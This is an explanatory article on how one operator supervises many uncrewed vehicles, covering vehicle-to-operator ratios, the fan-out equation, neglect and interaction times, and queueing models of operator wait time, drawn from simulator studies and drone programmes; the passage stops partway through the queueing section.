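# Supervisory control of many uncrewed vehicles by one operator

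## What it means for one person to supervise many vehicles

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches the result and steps in when something goes wrong, while a computer handles moment-to-moment control. Engineers had the idea by the 1970s, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed it for remotely controlled undersea machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It now applies to uncrewed vehicles in general, including aircraft, boats and ground robots.

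The operator is the person who supervises the vehicles and is responsible for the orders they receive. When a vehicle can operate without attention for several minutes, its operator can attend to another in the meantime. The number of operators and vehicles is usually given as a ratio, such as 1:4 for one operator with four vehicles or 2:10 for a team of two with ten. The ratio depends at least as much on the task, the operator's display and how often something goes wrong as on the vehicles themselves. Two people who quote the same ratio may also have counted different things.

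### From flying to setting goals

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define the term "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed action and then summarize the results for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to be involved.

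The strict definition of supervisory control requires the computer to close a control loop. One or more people set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information, while the computer senses what is happening and corrects its own actions. A drone that holds its height in a gust does this. Under the broader definition, the computer only has to turn a command into detailed actions or condense data into a display, even if it gets no immediate feedback. The two kinds of system can look identical to the supervisor, who sees everything through the computer, but only one that closes the loop can respond to something new while the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

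The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from what happened. A short essay by Sheridan in *Automation* lists diagnosing a problem as a separate step before intervening. The cycle doesn't limit the supervisor to one machine. Sheridan and Hennessy describe control "fanning out" from one supervisor and one computer to many low-level controllers. They also conjecture that a wider span of control makes it more likely that an inappropriate action will cause a loss of control, unless the subordinates can interpret a general command and deal with local matters themselves. This was the opinion of nine experts after a two-day meeting and was not based on an experiment, but it describes fairly well the problem that later designers of drone systems had to solve.

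A rescuer who flies a single drone by hand to search a valley for a missing walker must keep the aircraft steady, steer it along the slope, point the camera and study the picture, all at once. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) divides this work into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload (here, the camera). The operator or the automation must also check the aircraft's health from time to time. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so the rescuer must give most of her attention to flying and has less left for the search. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, a large American military drone, to operators who prioritized these loops wrongly.

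When the operator has four drones with autopilots, she draws a strip of the valley for each to cover, launches them and checks on each in turn. She looks at a shape under a tree, moves one route away from a power line, and calls a drone back when its battery runs low. Software runs the innermost control loop (flight control) and most of the next (navigation).

With forty drones, the operator doesn't have time even to draw the search strips. She outlines the valley on a map, and software divides it up, keeps the drones from colliding and replaces any that run short of power. She receives a series of doubtful pictures and decides which of them justify sending people up the hillside. She sets goals and judges results, and would have to look up where drone 27 is. Designers have to choose how much of each control loop to hand over to the software, because an operator who only judges results may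 start approving whatever it proposes.

### What the number counts

In the statement "One operator controls forty drones", the number may count vehicles in the air, vehicles that need decisions, groups that take a common order, tasks under way or, in a military unit, attacks that wait for approval. These counts can differ widely, as the rescuer's case shows. If each of her forty drones sends a doubtful picture every twenty minutes and she needs half a minute to judge one, two pictures arrive every minute and judging them takes all her time. With better detection software that sends a picture from each drone only once in 200 minutes, she spends six seconds a minute judging pictures from the same forty drones, as much as she would spend on four drones with the poorer software.

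*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six trained pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing on the company's delivery simulator, in two one-hour sessions each. Each pilot was responsible for about 30 aircraft in flight in one session and an average of about 76 in the other. Workload estimated from wearable sensors did not differ significantly between the sessions and mostly stayed in the normal range. The pilots looked most at the display of crewed air traffic and less at Wing's display of its own drones. The drones flew their deliveries without help. The pilots' job was to watch for other aircraft and bad weather, and their main remedy was to pause the whole operation, so they had hardly more decisions to make with 76 aircraft than with 30.

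Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. Six pilots are too few to support that conclusion, and all of them did the busier session second, after an hour's practice. Their narrower claim, that the ratio of aircraft to pilots is unlikely to be the most important measure for drones this self-sufficient, is easier to accept. In the busy session, the simulated fleet held 446 aircraft and the software would have allowed a pilot up to 200 in flight. A headline about the same hour of one pilot's work could therefore use 446, 200 or 76.

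When one person is said to supervise a large number of vehicles, the operator is often commanding them as a group. Chinese state television has shown a system called Atlas, whose command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones under a single person. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* adds that nobody has verified the claim independently. If it is true, the drones coordinate among themselves and the person commands them as one unit, so the number mainly reflects what the software and radio links can handle. It would not show how many aircraft that person could manage on separate tasks.

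The number of vehicles one person supervises can also differ from the number of tasks. Skydio, an American drone maker, sells software that lets one pilot operate up to four of its aircraft. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article sponsored by Skydio that gives the firm's own account, describes a police pilot summoning a second drone to relieve one whose battery is failing over an emergency. The pilot then has two vehicles but only one task. The same pilot might instead start four inspections at four sites, which is a different job even though the ratio of vehicles to pilots looks only a little higher.

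In other systems the operator supervises a group for most of the flight and flies each vehicle manually at the end. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes one such system, which carries cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, software routes the whole group, and the drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator switches between drones with a click and takes manual control only for the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month. Because the operator can fly only one drone manually at a time, the spacing of arrivals limits the group more than its size does.

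When the vehicles carry weapons, the number that matters may be the number of engagements (single uses of force against one target or group of targets) rather than the number of vehicles. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly had its first success with one operator, one scout drone and two bombers, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The operator finds a target with the scout and the bombers attack it automatically, so the operator makes one decision to use force for three vehicles. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, keeps drones circling in an area until the operator orders strikes on targets that he or she has identified. Ten drones might circle over an empty road for an hour without the operator having to make a decision. If a column of vehicles then appeared, the operator could have to make several within a minute.

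Because of such differences, older research never produced an agreed maximum. Cummings and colleagues collected simulator studies of one person with several vehicles and extracted the largest number that operators handled effectively in each. Operators could handle one aircraft when they had to navigate and run the payload with little help, and two with an autopilot or audible alerts. Studies of simulated combat drones gave four or five, and a study of munitions that search for their own targets gave eight. The highest number was twelve, for Tomahawk cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. The studies differed in how much they automated and in what their designers meant by control, and in most of them, operators counted as effective if an expert observer considered their performance acceptable. The missile study's maximum of twelve therefore can't be assumed to apply to camera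 drones, which are operated under different conditions.

### What limits the operator

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's mental and physical capacity. It rises when several events happen at once. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports an online study in which people followed missions with several small drones. Median workload ratings were 66 and 72.5 in two calmer scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in two where several events coincided. In the busier scenarios at least one drone also failed to respond correctly, so the coinciding events do not account for the whole difference. The participants came from a crowdsourcing website and were not practised operators.

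Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person can fail at the first of these steps without feeling any strain. A few of Wing's pilots were slow to notice a change in the weather report on their screen, although their workload was unremarkable and the new weather called for a pause in flights.

Attention switching is moving attention from one vehicle or task to another, which takes time and causes errors. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a three-dimensional display for drone fleets, explains that as a fleet grows, the operator must alternate between individual drones and the purpose of the whole mission. Many control stations make switching harder than necessary by spreading information about the same situation across camera feeds, instrument panels and a flat map. The operator then has to mentally rotate one view to match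 it with another.

Trust affects all of these. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an operator who does not trust the automation to carry out a command spends extra time checking it, and beyond some point would rather do the job by hand. This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, so a reliable vehicle that gives its operator no evidence of its reliability may take up as much attention as an unreliable one.

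### Why organisations want to invert the ratio

An uncrewed aircraft ordinarily needs several people to operate it. The Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two when Cummings and colleagues wrote, and The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drones can need up to six people, including maintenance, unless they simply follow a programmed path. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) describes a military effort to cut staff by having one operator supervise several vehicles. Speed is another reason to do this. A Ukrainian drone operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had stopped massed assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown singly.

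Delivery firms want each pilot to supervise several drones because a pilot who must watch one drone carrying one parcel is worse value than a van driver with a whole round of parcels. Skydio calls staffing the biggest hurdle for police forces and utilities that want to expand their drone programmes. Regulation is an obstacle for all of them. In the United States, one person may not act as remote pilot for more than one small civil aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, has begun to grant these waivers. Las Vegas police received one for four drones per pilot in September 2025, and by Skydio's count thirteen more organisations have since received waivers.

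One operator controlled three uncrewed aircraft at once in early tests at Desert Center, California, between 7 and 17 January 2003, according to the Office of Naval Research's press release *Robo-Gung-Ho* (2003). The aircraft were Dakotas, with a 16-foot wingspan and a take-off weight of 200 pounds. Geneva Aerospace had fitted them with a control system that allowed anything from simplified manual flight to fully automatic missions. The operator directed them through mock reconnaissance and strike sorties.

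*One Man, Many Robots*, a press report on the flights, called this a first-of-its-kind test by "a lone pilot", though it described the manoeuvres as "pretty basic". The operator was not a qualified pilot, which was part of the point for the sponsors. A separate launch and recovery authority got the aircraft airborne, handed them over at an agreed point and took them back for the landing, so one person controlled all three only in the middle of the flight. The release does not include a measure of the operator's workload during that period. In a later Boeing demonstration, one person directed three ScanEagle drones in a search for moving vehicles. Smithsonian Magazine estimated that he replaced six people, because each aircraft normally needs one operator for the route and another for the camera.

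Moving from several operators per vehicle to several vehicles per operator adds work as well as removing it. Draper and van Breda (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO report on supervising uncrewed vehicles, point out that when a vehicle can make its own decisions, the operator has the new duty of quickly judging whether each decision is appropriate and how it affects the rest of the mission.

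Anyone who sets a ratio, or has to judge one that a supplier or a commander claims, therefore needs answers to a series of questions. They are easiest to take in this order:

1. How long can each vehicle carry on usefully by itself, and how long does the operator need each time it calls for attention? Together these give a first estimate of the number.
2. What happens when two vehicles need the operator at the same moment, and how much does the one that waits lose?
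3. How heavy is the operator's workload in practice, what does each switch of attention cost, and what does the operator fail to notice?
4. Which decisions does each vehicle make without asking, and can the operator still catch a wrong one?
5. Does the operator steer vehicles one by one, call up prepared group manoeuvres, or state a goal and leave the method to the software?
6. If the vehicles coordinate among themselves as a swarm, can the operator predict and redirect the whole?
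7. Has anyone tried the arrangement outdoors, at full size, with equipment that breaks?
8. Who launches, repairs, reloads and relieves, and what is the ratio once those people are in it?
9. If the vehicles attack, does the operator have the time and the information to refuse?

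## Estimating the number from how long each vehicle can be left alone

If a drone needs its operator for ten seconds in every minute, she has fifty seconds for other drones. Most estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise start with this arithmetic. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably while the operator ignores it, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time it needs attention. Together they give the fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can keep usefully active at the same time.

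### The fan-out equation

In 2004 two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed that

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Activity time is how long a vehicle makes useful progress after a command, whether or not the operator is watching it. It can be longer than neglect time, because many vehicles keep working while the operator deals with them. Olsen and Wood call the share of the interaction time during which the vehicle is also active the overlap, so that

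$$\text{activity time} = \text{overlap} \times \text{interaction time} + \text{neglect time}$$

Dividing by interaction time gives

$$\text{fan-out} = \text{overlap} + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

When the vehicle keeps working throughout the interaction, the overlap is 1 and the fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the vehicle the operator is attending to. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1, but the driver cannot neglect it for more than an instant, and the fan-out is about one car. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so its overlap is 0. It may then run for months after a day of setup, which makes its fan-out very high.

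Suppose the rescuer searching a valley can leave each drone alone for 50 seconds and needs 10 seconds to instruct it when she returns, and that each drone keeps searching while she instructs it. The fan-out is 50/10 + 1, or six. After instructing one drone, she spends 50 seconds on the other five and returns to the first just as its neglect time runs out. If each drone instead hovers while she instructs it, she can still handle six, but only five are searching at any time. The overlap is then zero, and the equation gives five.

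The fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. Doubling the neglect time to 100 seconds raises the fan-out to 11, and so does halving the interaction time to 5 seconds. If each interaction takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 3.5, so the operator can supervise three drones with ten seconds to spare in each round. With four, she would get back to each drone ten seconds late.

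Six drones is therefore the maximum, and a poor number to assign her in practice. They leave her no spare time, so if one difficult picture takes her half a minute, every other drone has to wait.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) expresses the same relation as robot attention demand, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction and neglect time. For the rescuer's drones this is 10/60, so each takes a sixth of her attention, and the fan-out is the reciprocal, six. An experimenter can estimate attention demand with a single robot by giving the operator a second job and measuring how much of it gets done. In *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people working with a remote search-and-rescue robot, the estimated fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not, which correspond to about 43% and 60% of the person's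 time.

Researchers still use the equation to decide what to test. *FleetScape* timed operators in three pilot studies. Replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds, and taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning took about 38. Relaunching a drone after charging took only about 5 seconds of attention, and each drone needed it about once every 526 seconds. The equation suggested a fleet of about ten, so the main experiment tested fleets of five, ten and fifteen. Using the estimate to choose a range of fleet sizes is sensible because the experiment can then determine how many drones one operator can manage.

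*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot arms that teach themselves tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod, goes further on less evidence. One arm practised by itself for 17 to 41 minutes, depending on the task, and needed a person's help for a total of only 21 to 45 seconds. From this the paper estimates that ten arms would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. By the same arithmetic, a fully occupied operator could supervise 32 arms on the most demanding task and 117 on the least. The paper makes clear that nobody ran even ten arms together, and two arms could still jam in the same minute when the operator's average load is only 30%.

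### What fills the interaction time

Interaction time covers much more than pressing buttons. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts:

- monitoring all the robots and selecting the one that needs attention next
- switching context, which means recovering the goals and problems of that robot
- solving its problem and planning what it should do
- expressing the plan as a command

They found that the last of these was a minor part when there were several robots, so faster controls save less time than a designer might hope.

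Selecting the next vehicle takes longer as the fleet grows, and Olsen and Goodrich discuss how software could shorten it. Showing the operator each robot in a fixed rotation removes the choice, but a security guard whose screen steps through the cameras in turn will miss a fast intruder. Software could instead rank the robots by apparent need, but if lack of progress counts as need, a robot with a broken wheel will keep appearing at the top of the list even when it would be best to abandon it. Software that picks the vehicle may even make switching context slower, because the operator doesn't know why it chose that one. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that recovering context limited fan-out more than anything else, whatever the robots could do. They had no measurements of how long it took, but later experimenters obtained them.

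If interaction time rises with the number of vehicles, the simple equation overestimates how many vehicles one operator can control. Suppose the rescuer needs ten seconds per interaction when she controls one drone, and each additional drone adds half a second to every interaction. The most drones she can control then falls from six to five. Doubling the neglect time to 100 seconds raises it only to eight, compared with eleven under the simple equation. Better autopilots still help, but each improvement adds fewer vehicles than the last.

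### The maze races

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The resulting neglect times were much longer than those in real use, because users intervened sooner. Videotapes showed that users redirected a robot heading for a dead end long before it got stuck. They often didn't trust it to get past small obstacles, so they set it short, safe goals. The method also ignored overlap. A supplier's claim may contain the same error if it is based on a trial of the vehicle alone, which shows how long the vehicle can run unattended but not how long its operator will be willing to leave it.

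They instead measured activity time, which runs from each command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. To measure fan-out, they gave the user many more robots than anyone could handle and counted how many were moving on average. Much of the interaction happens in the user's head and can't be timed directly, so they calculated a value for it by dividing activity time by fan-out. They called this value interaction effort and used it only to compare designs.

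With these measurements, the equation is nearly true by definition. If robots move for 15 seconds after each command and five are moving on average, the operator must be sending a command about every 3 seconds. Interaction effort is therefore roughly the average time between commands, whichever robot receives them. The experiments could still test whether this interval stays the same when the robots improve but the display does not.

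Some of the first paid volunteers just waited for the time to run out and collected their money, so Olsen and Wood turned the experiment into races with cash prizes. Eight people sat in a room at identical workstations, each with 18 simulated robots and a maze that hid ten targets. They steered each robot by dragging a small square to where it should go. Simple robots drove straight toward the square and stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots could glance off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. Planning robots could see a short distance around them and find a way through. Each person ran eight races, making 64 runs per competition.

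The table gives the mean fan-out from three of these competitions, with interaction effort in brackets.

| Robot type | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 (3.06) | 1.84 (2.88) | 1.12 (4.48) |
| Bouncing | 2.94 (2.77) | 3.36 (3.38) | 2.47 (3.47) |
| Planning | 5.11 (2.88) | 9.09 (2.69) | 3.97 (3.63) |

With 35% obstacles, people kept more than three times as many planning robots moving as simple ones, while interaction effort hardly changed. Reducing the obstacles to 22% almost doubled the fan-out of the planning robots. Interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robot types in either competition, as Olsen and Wood had predicted. This is modest support for their prediction, though, because each competition had only eight people, and interaction effort ranged from 2.69 to 3.38 in the second.

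The small display cut the resolution from 1600 by 1200 pixels to 800 by 600, so users had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by about a quarter for the bouncing and planning robots, as expected with a worse display. For the simple robots it rose by 46%, and the equation failed, because the display should have raised it equally with every robot. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that at a fan-out of 1.12 a person is tied to a single robot, issuing one command after another and hardly planning, which is a different kind of work.

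A fourth competition varied the robots' speed. Faster robots reach trouble sooner, and the fan-out of the simple robots fell from 2.54 at speed 3 to 0.89 at speed 9, where users could not keep even one moving all the time. For the bouncing robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 at speed 3 to 1.62 at speed 15, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in interaction effort to users having fewer moving robots to monitor and switch between. If so, interaction time depends on fan-out, even though fan-out is supposed to be the equation's result.

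The speed results also show that a high fan-out does not necessarily mean a lot of work gets done. If the speed settings are proportional to actual speed, multiplying speed by the number of moving robots gives the ground covered. For the bouncing robots, this product rises from about 13 to 24 as the fan-out drops by nearly two thirds. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that an engineer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which does not help if the aim is to reach a target quickly. A claim that one person supervises more vehicles than before should therefore come with a measure of the work done.

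All these robots were simulated and never crashed. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and so intervene sooner, which would reduce activity time and therefore fan-out.

### The plateau and the saturated task

The most direct way to find the number is to add vehicles until the results stop improving. Olsen and Wood call this level the fan-out plateau. Beyond it the operator has no attention left, and surplus vehicles may make the results worse if they still need attention. An experimenter chooses a measure of success, such as the time to find every target, and runs the task at each fleet size. Several people have to repeat each run because people and tasks vary. Realistic tasks last from 20 minutes to several hours, so the experiment soon takes too long to be practical. Giving the operator more vehicles than they can handle and counting the active ones takes much less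 time, but the surplus vehicles add some mental load.

Results can also level off because more vehicles would not help with the task, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. If a maze contains two targets, a third robot sent to touch them is wasted. Crowding has the same effect. In the early trials, all the robots started in one corner and were useful only at the edge of the explored area, so users drove the leading robots and left the rest behind. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze removed the problem but made the task somewhat less realistic. When users could see the whole maze from the start, they had little to search for and saturation came much sooner, so all the races used mazes in which each area stayed dark until a robot had visited it.

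To detect saturation, an experimenter can plot the number of active vehicles against the remaining work. Olsen and Wood did this for 18 runs with planning robots and found that the number of active robots fell as users found the targets. Checking the operator's free time helps to show whether the task or the operator sets the limit. If results have levelled off but the operator can still do much of a second job, such as mental arithmetic, the limit probably lies in the task. Without this check, someone testing a police drone team on a quiet night may mistake a shortage of incidents for the pilot's limit.

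### Neglect tolerance as a curve

Neglect time depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, made that standard explicit by measuring how a robot's performance declines under neglect and how it recovers once the operator returns. A designer sets the lowest acceptable performance and reads the neglect time and interaction time off the two curves. Crandall and colleagues call this pair of times the robot's neglect tolerance. A higher standard shortens the neglect time and so reduces the number of vehicles one operator can control. The method assumes that neglect never improves performance, although a swarm can sometimes benefit from being left alone for a while.

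They measured the curves with 40 students who had never driven the robots. Each student left a simulated robot alone for a set period while driving a second robot or doing two-digit sums, then came back to it. Performance was the robot's speed toward its goal as a fraction of the best possible speed. Some students steered by joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some laid out a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with waypoints still performed at about 40% of its capacity, while robots controlled by the other two methods had dropped to zero or close to it.

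Eight experienced users repeated the comparison of waypoints and junction commands using a real robot in a condemned building, with the video game Tetris as the distraction. This time junction commands gave the better peak performance, though it still decayed faster than with waypoints. The real robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so it could not always match a waypoint on the map to the right place on the floor. The better method depended on whether the operator needed high performance from each robot or free time for others, a trade-off that a single fan-out figure would not have shown.

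Crandall and colleagues also adapted the estimate to mixed teams. Under their test, a team is feasible if each vehicle's neglect time is at least as long as the operator needs to serve all the others once. For example, if two drones have neglect times of 50 seconds, a ground robot has one of 15, and each needs 10 seconds of attention, the drones pass but the ground robot fails, because serving both drones takes 20 seconds. The test is stricter than necessary, since an operator who returned to the ground robot after each drone would never leave it for more than 10 seconds and could run all three. It fits an operator who serves the vehicles in strict rotation, which few people do when one vehicle needs attention much more often than the rest.

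The team then tested whether curves from a small experiment could predict how well a larger team of robots would do. Thirteen people supplied the curves, mostly by driving one robot alongside distractions, and 24 others each ran three simulated robots under four mixes of control methods. The predicted ranking of the mixes almost matched the observed one, and the predicted times were close too, except in complicated mazes with the more basic control method, where people finished much faster than predicted. They had stationed robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear nearby. The prediction method treats each robot's job as separate, but any robot could collect any goal, and the operators took advantage of that. *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2011) later extended the approach to allow for false alarms,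 using humanoid soccer robots.

### Predicting a team from a different team

An organisation that has tested two vehicles per operator usually wants to predict how an operator would do with six or eight. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested how far such a prediction can extend. Twelve people used two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions to fetch objects from an unknown maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a camera picture. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end, which were counted as lost.

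The number of objects levelled off at six robots, while losses rose clearly between four and six. Crandall and Cummings put the real fan-out at four to six, with the best number depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. A rescue service willing to lose a drone to find a survivor would therefore need a different number from a firm that inspects roofs.

Their companion paper, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), lists the times behind these scores. Interaction time fell slightly, from 18.2 seconds with two robots to 15.7 with eight, while neglect time more than doubled, from 22.3 to 52.2 seconds, although the robots were the same. Neglect time rose partly because people with two robots changed their routes whenever the robots seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight let them continue. The robots in larger teams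 also had longer journeys because those teams went deeper into the maze.

A trial with too few vehicles can make the simple estimate too low, because the operator may look fully occupied when only filling the time. The estimate is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. It gives about 2.2 robots from the averages for two-robot teams (Crandall and Cummings report 2.45) and 4.3 from those for eight-robot teams. A manager using the two-robot figure would have concluded that two robots were already the limit.

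Crandall and Cummings compared this estimate with three others. Counting the robots in motion gave about four when people had eight, but too few in smaller teams. Adding the time robots spent waiting for attention made the estimates steadier but too low. A method based on performance curves gave three robots from most team sizes and five from one other size. None of the four methods gave estimates that consistently fell within the range of four to six.

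They then replaced the single number with a simulation. From the sessions at one team size, they modelled how a robot performs with and without attention, how the operator chooses the next robot and how long that choice takes. They ran the model 10,000 times for each prediction and obtained two curves, one for objects collected and one for robots lost at every team size. A manager can use such curves to compare the extra objects collected with the extra robots lost when a robot is added. The predictions followed the real trends but were slightly pessimistic, and they became less accurate the further the predicted team size was from the measured one. Predictions based on two-robot sessions were the least accurate, since the operator's habits change with the size of the fleet. A trial meant to justify eight vehicles per operator should therefore include sessions with six or eight.

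## Correcting the estimate for vehicles that wait their turn

The rescuer's estimate of six drones holds only if each drone calls for her attention just as she finishes with the last one. In practice, the calls bunch together. If two drones find doubtful shapes at the same moment, one has to wait ten seconds while she deals with the other. She may also be studying the map when a drone stops, and not notice for half a minute. The fan-out equation leaves out both delays, so its estimate is too high.

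Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the assumptions behind the error. Under the equation's assumptions, calls arrive one at a time and are answered at once. The operator is also assumed never to sit idle while a vehicle needs help and always to pick the right vehicle, and average times replace times that vary a good deal. Relaxing these assumptions requires estimating wait time, the time a vehicle needs attention and does not get it.

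### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divided wait time by its cause:

- **Interaction wait time (WTI):** the vehicle performs poorly while the operator works out what is wrong, decides what to do and sends the command. It is very short when someone steers by joystick and can be long when an aircraft needs a new mission.
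- **Queueing wait time (WTQ):** the vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one.
- **Situation-awareness wait time (WTSA):** the vehicle waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. This can last from seconds to minutes.

They add the last two together:

$$\text{WT} = \sum_{i=1}^{X} \text{WTQ}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{Y} \text{WTSA}_j$$

Here X is the number of queues that form and Y the number of periods in which the operator misses something. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the revised fan-out is

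$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT(WTI)} + \text{WT}} + 1$$

IT(WTI) means an interaction time that already includes the interaction wait, not IT multiplied by WTI. Since WT is a sum of waits, the neglect and interaction times have to cover the same period as those waits.

The rescuer's original estimate was 50/10 + 1, or six. If each call also waits 5 seconds in a queue, the estimate falls to 50/15 + 1, or 4.3. If she takes another 10 seconds to notice each call, it falls to 50/25 + 1, or three. Her drones are as capable as before, and she answers each call just as quickly once she gets to it.

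The formula is crude because adding the queueing wait to the denominator counts some of the operator's work twice. While one drone queues, the operator is busy with another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell justify the addition on the grounds that waiting prolongs the time a vehicle spends performing badly. They offer the result as a more cautious upper limit and don't claim that it predicts the exact number of vehicles.

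Waits also grow with the size of the fleet, so the formula's estimate depends on how many vehicles the operator was controlling when the waits were measured. Suppose someone measures the waits with four vehicles and the formula gives three. The limit probably lies between three and four, because waits would be shorter with three vehicles and the estimate would rise. If the formula gives six, the limit probably lies between four and six, because waits would be longer in a larger fleet.

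### Four strike aircraft and one operator

Cummings and Mitchell tested the formula in a simulator called MAUVE, in which one person supervised four identical aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft set off with their targets and routes already planned. The operator watched their progress, changed plans when threats or targets changed, and answered questions from a simulated superior. In most versions the operator also had to arm and fire the weapons within set time windows.

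The simulation ran faster than real time to fit a strike of several hours into 30 minutes. This shortened the vehicles' neglect times without speeding up the operator's thinking, so the test was probably harder than a real strike with four aircraft would be.

Twelve people took part. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training corps, nine had flown aircraft, and none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with thirteen. Three people worked at each of four levels of decision support:

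| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed target times, arrival times and the next expected action in a text table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline reaching 15 minutes ahead |
| Active | Also marked periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule |
| Superactive | Used the timeline and armed and fired by itself, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

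The superactive level is a form of management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects in time.

Waits from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, against 82 for interaction and 35 for queueing. They made up 63% of all waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. An operator typically forgot to arm and fire, which left an aircraft circling over its target, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without redirecting it.

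The simulator recorded a loss of awareness when an aircraft had a problem and the operator was not doing any task. It relied on mouse clicks and time stamps, so it could have recorded one when the operator was sitting still and thinking about the problem. Some of the 264 seconds may therefore have been interaction time.

In the busier session, including the waits cut the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of decision support. The 36% cut was at the superactive level, where the software did the arming and firing and the operator should have had the fewest delays. Cuts of this size would reduce the rescuer's six drones to just under four at best and two at worst. At the active level, the operators could not effectively control even the four aircraft they had.

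Operators at the active level did badly because they spent spare moments trying to remove the overloads the software predicted. Each change to the schedule could create another conflict, and meanwhile they lost track of what the aircraft were doing. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller report on the experiment, adds that the superactive level scored best on several measures but had more friendly targets destroyed by mistake. A capacity estimate based on waiting would miss these errors because it measures how promptly the operator and the software act, not whether they act correctly.

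The ranking of the levels is uncertain because each had only three people. Awareness waits did not differ significantly across the four levels overall, although the active and superactive levels differed in the busier session. The number of replanning events had a clearer effect. The finding that awareness waits outweighed queueing is better supported, since the proportions of the three waits did not differ significantly across levels.

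### The operator as a server in a queue

Utilisation is the share of the operator's time spent on tasks that require action. If each drone needs 10 seconds in every 60, four drones take up 40 seconds, a utilisation of 67%, and five take up 83%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one of missile control, in which performance fell significantly when utilisation exceeded 70%.

Engineers use queueing theory to estimate how long a vehicle waits, which utilisation does not show. They also apply the theory to telephone exchanges and shop counters. Here the operator is the server and the vehicles' calls are the customers. Nehme argues for modelling the operator as a single server because people solve complex problems one at a time, even if they can take in simple perceptual information in parallel, as drivers do. Earlier researchers modelled air traffic controllers the same way.

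In the simplest queue, calls arrive at random, interactions vary at random around their average length, and the operator answers calls in the order they arrive. The mean wait before the operator responds is

$$\text{mean wait} = \text{interaction time} \times \frac{\text{utilisation}}{1 - \text{utilisation}}$$

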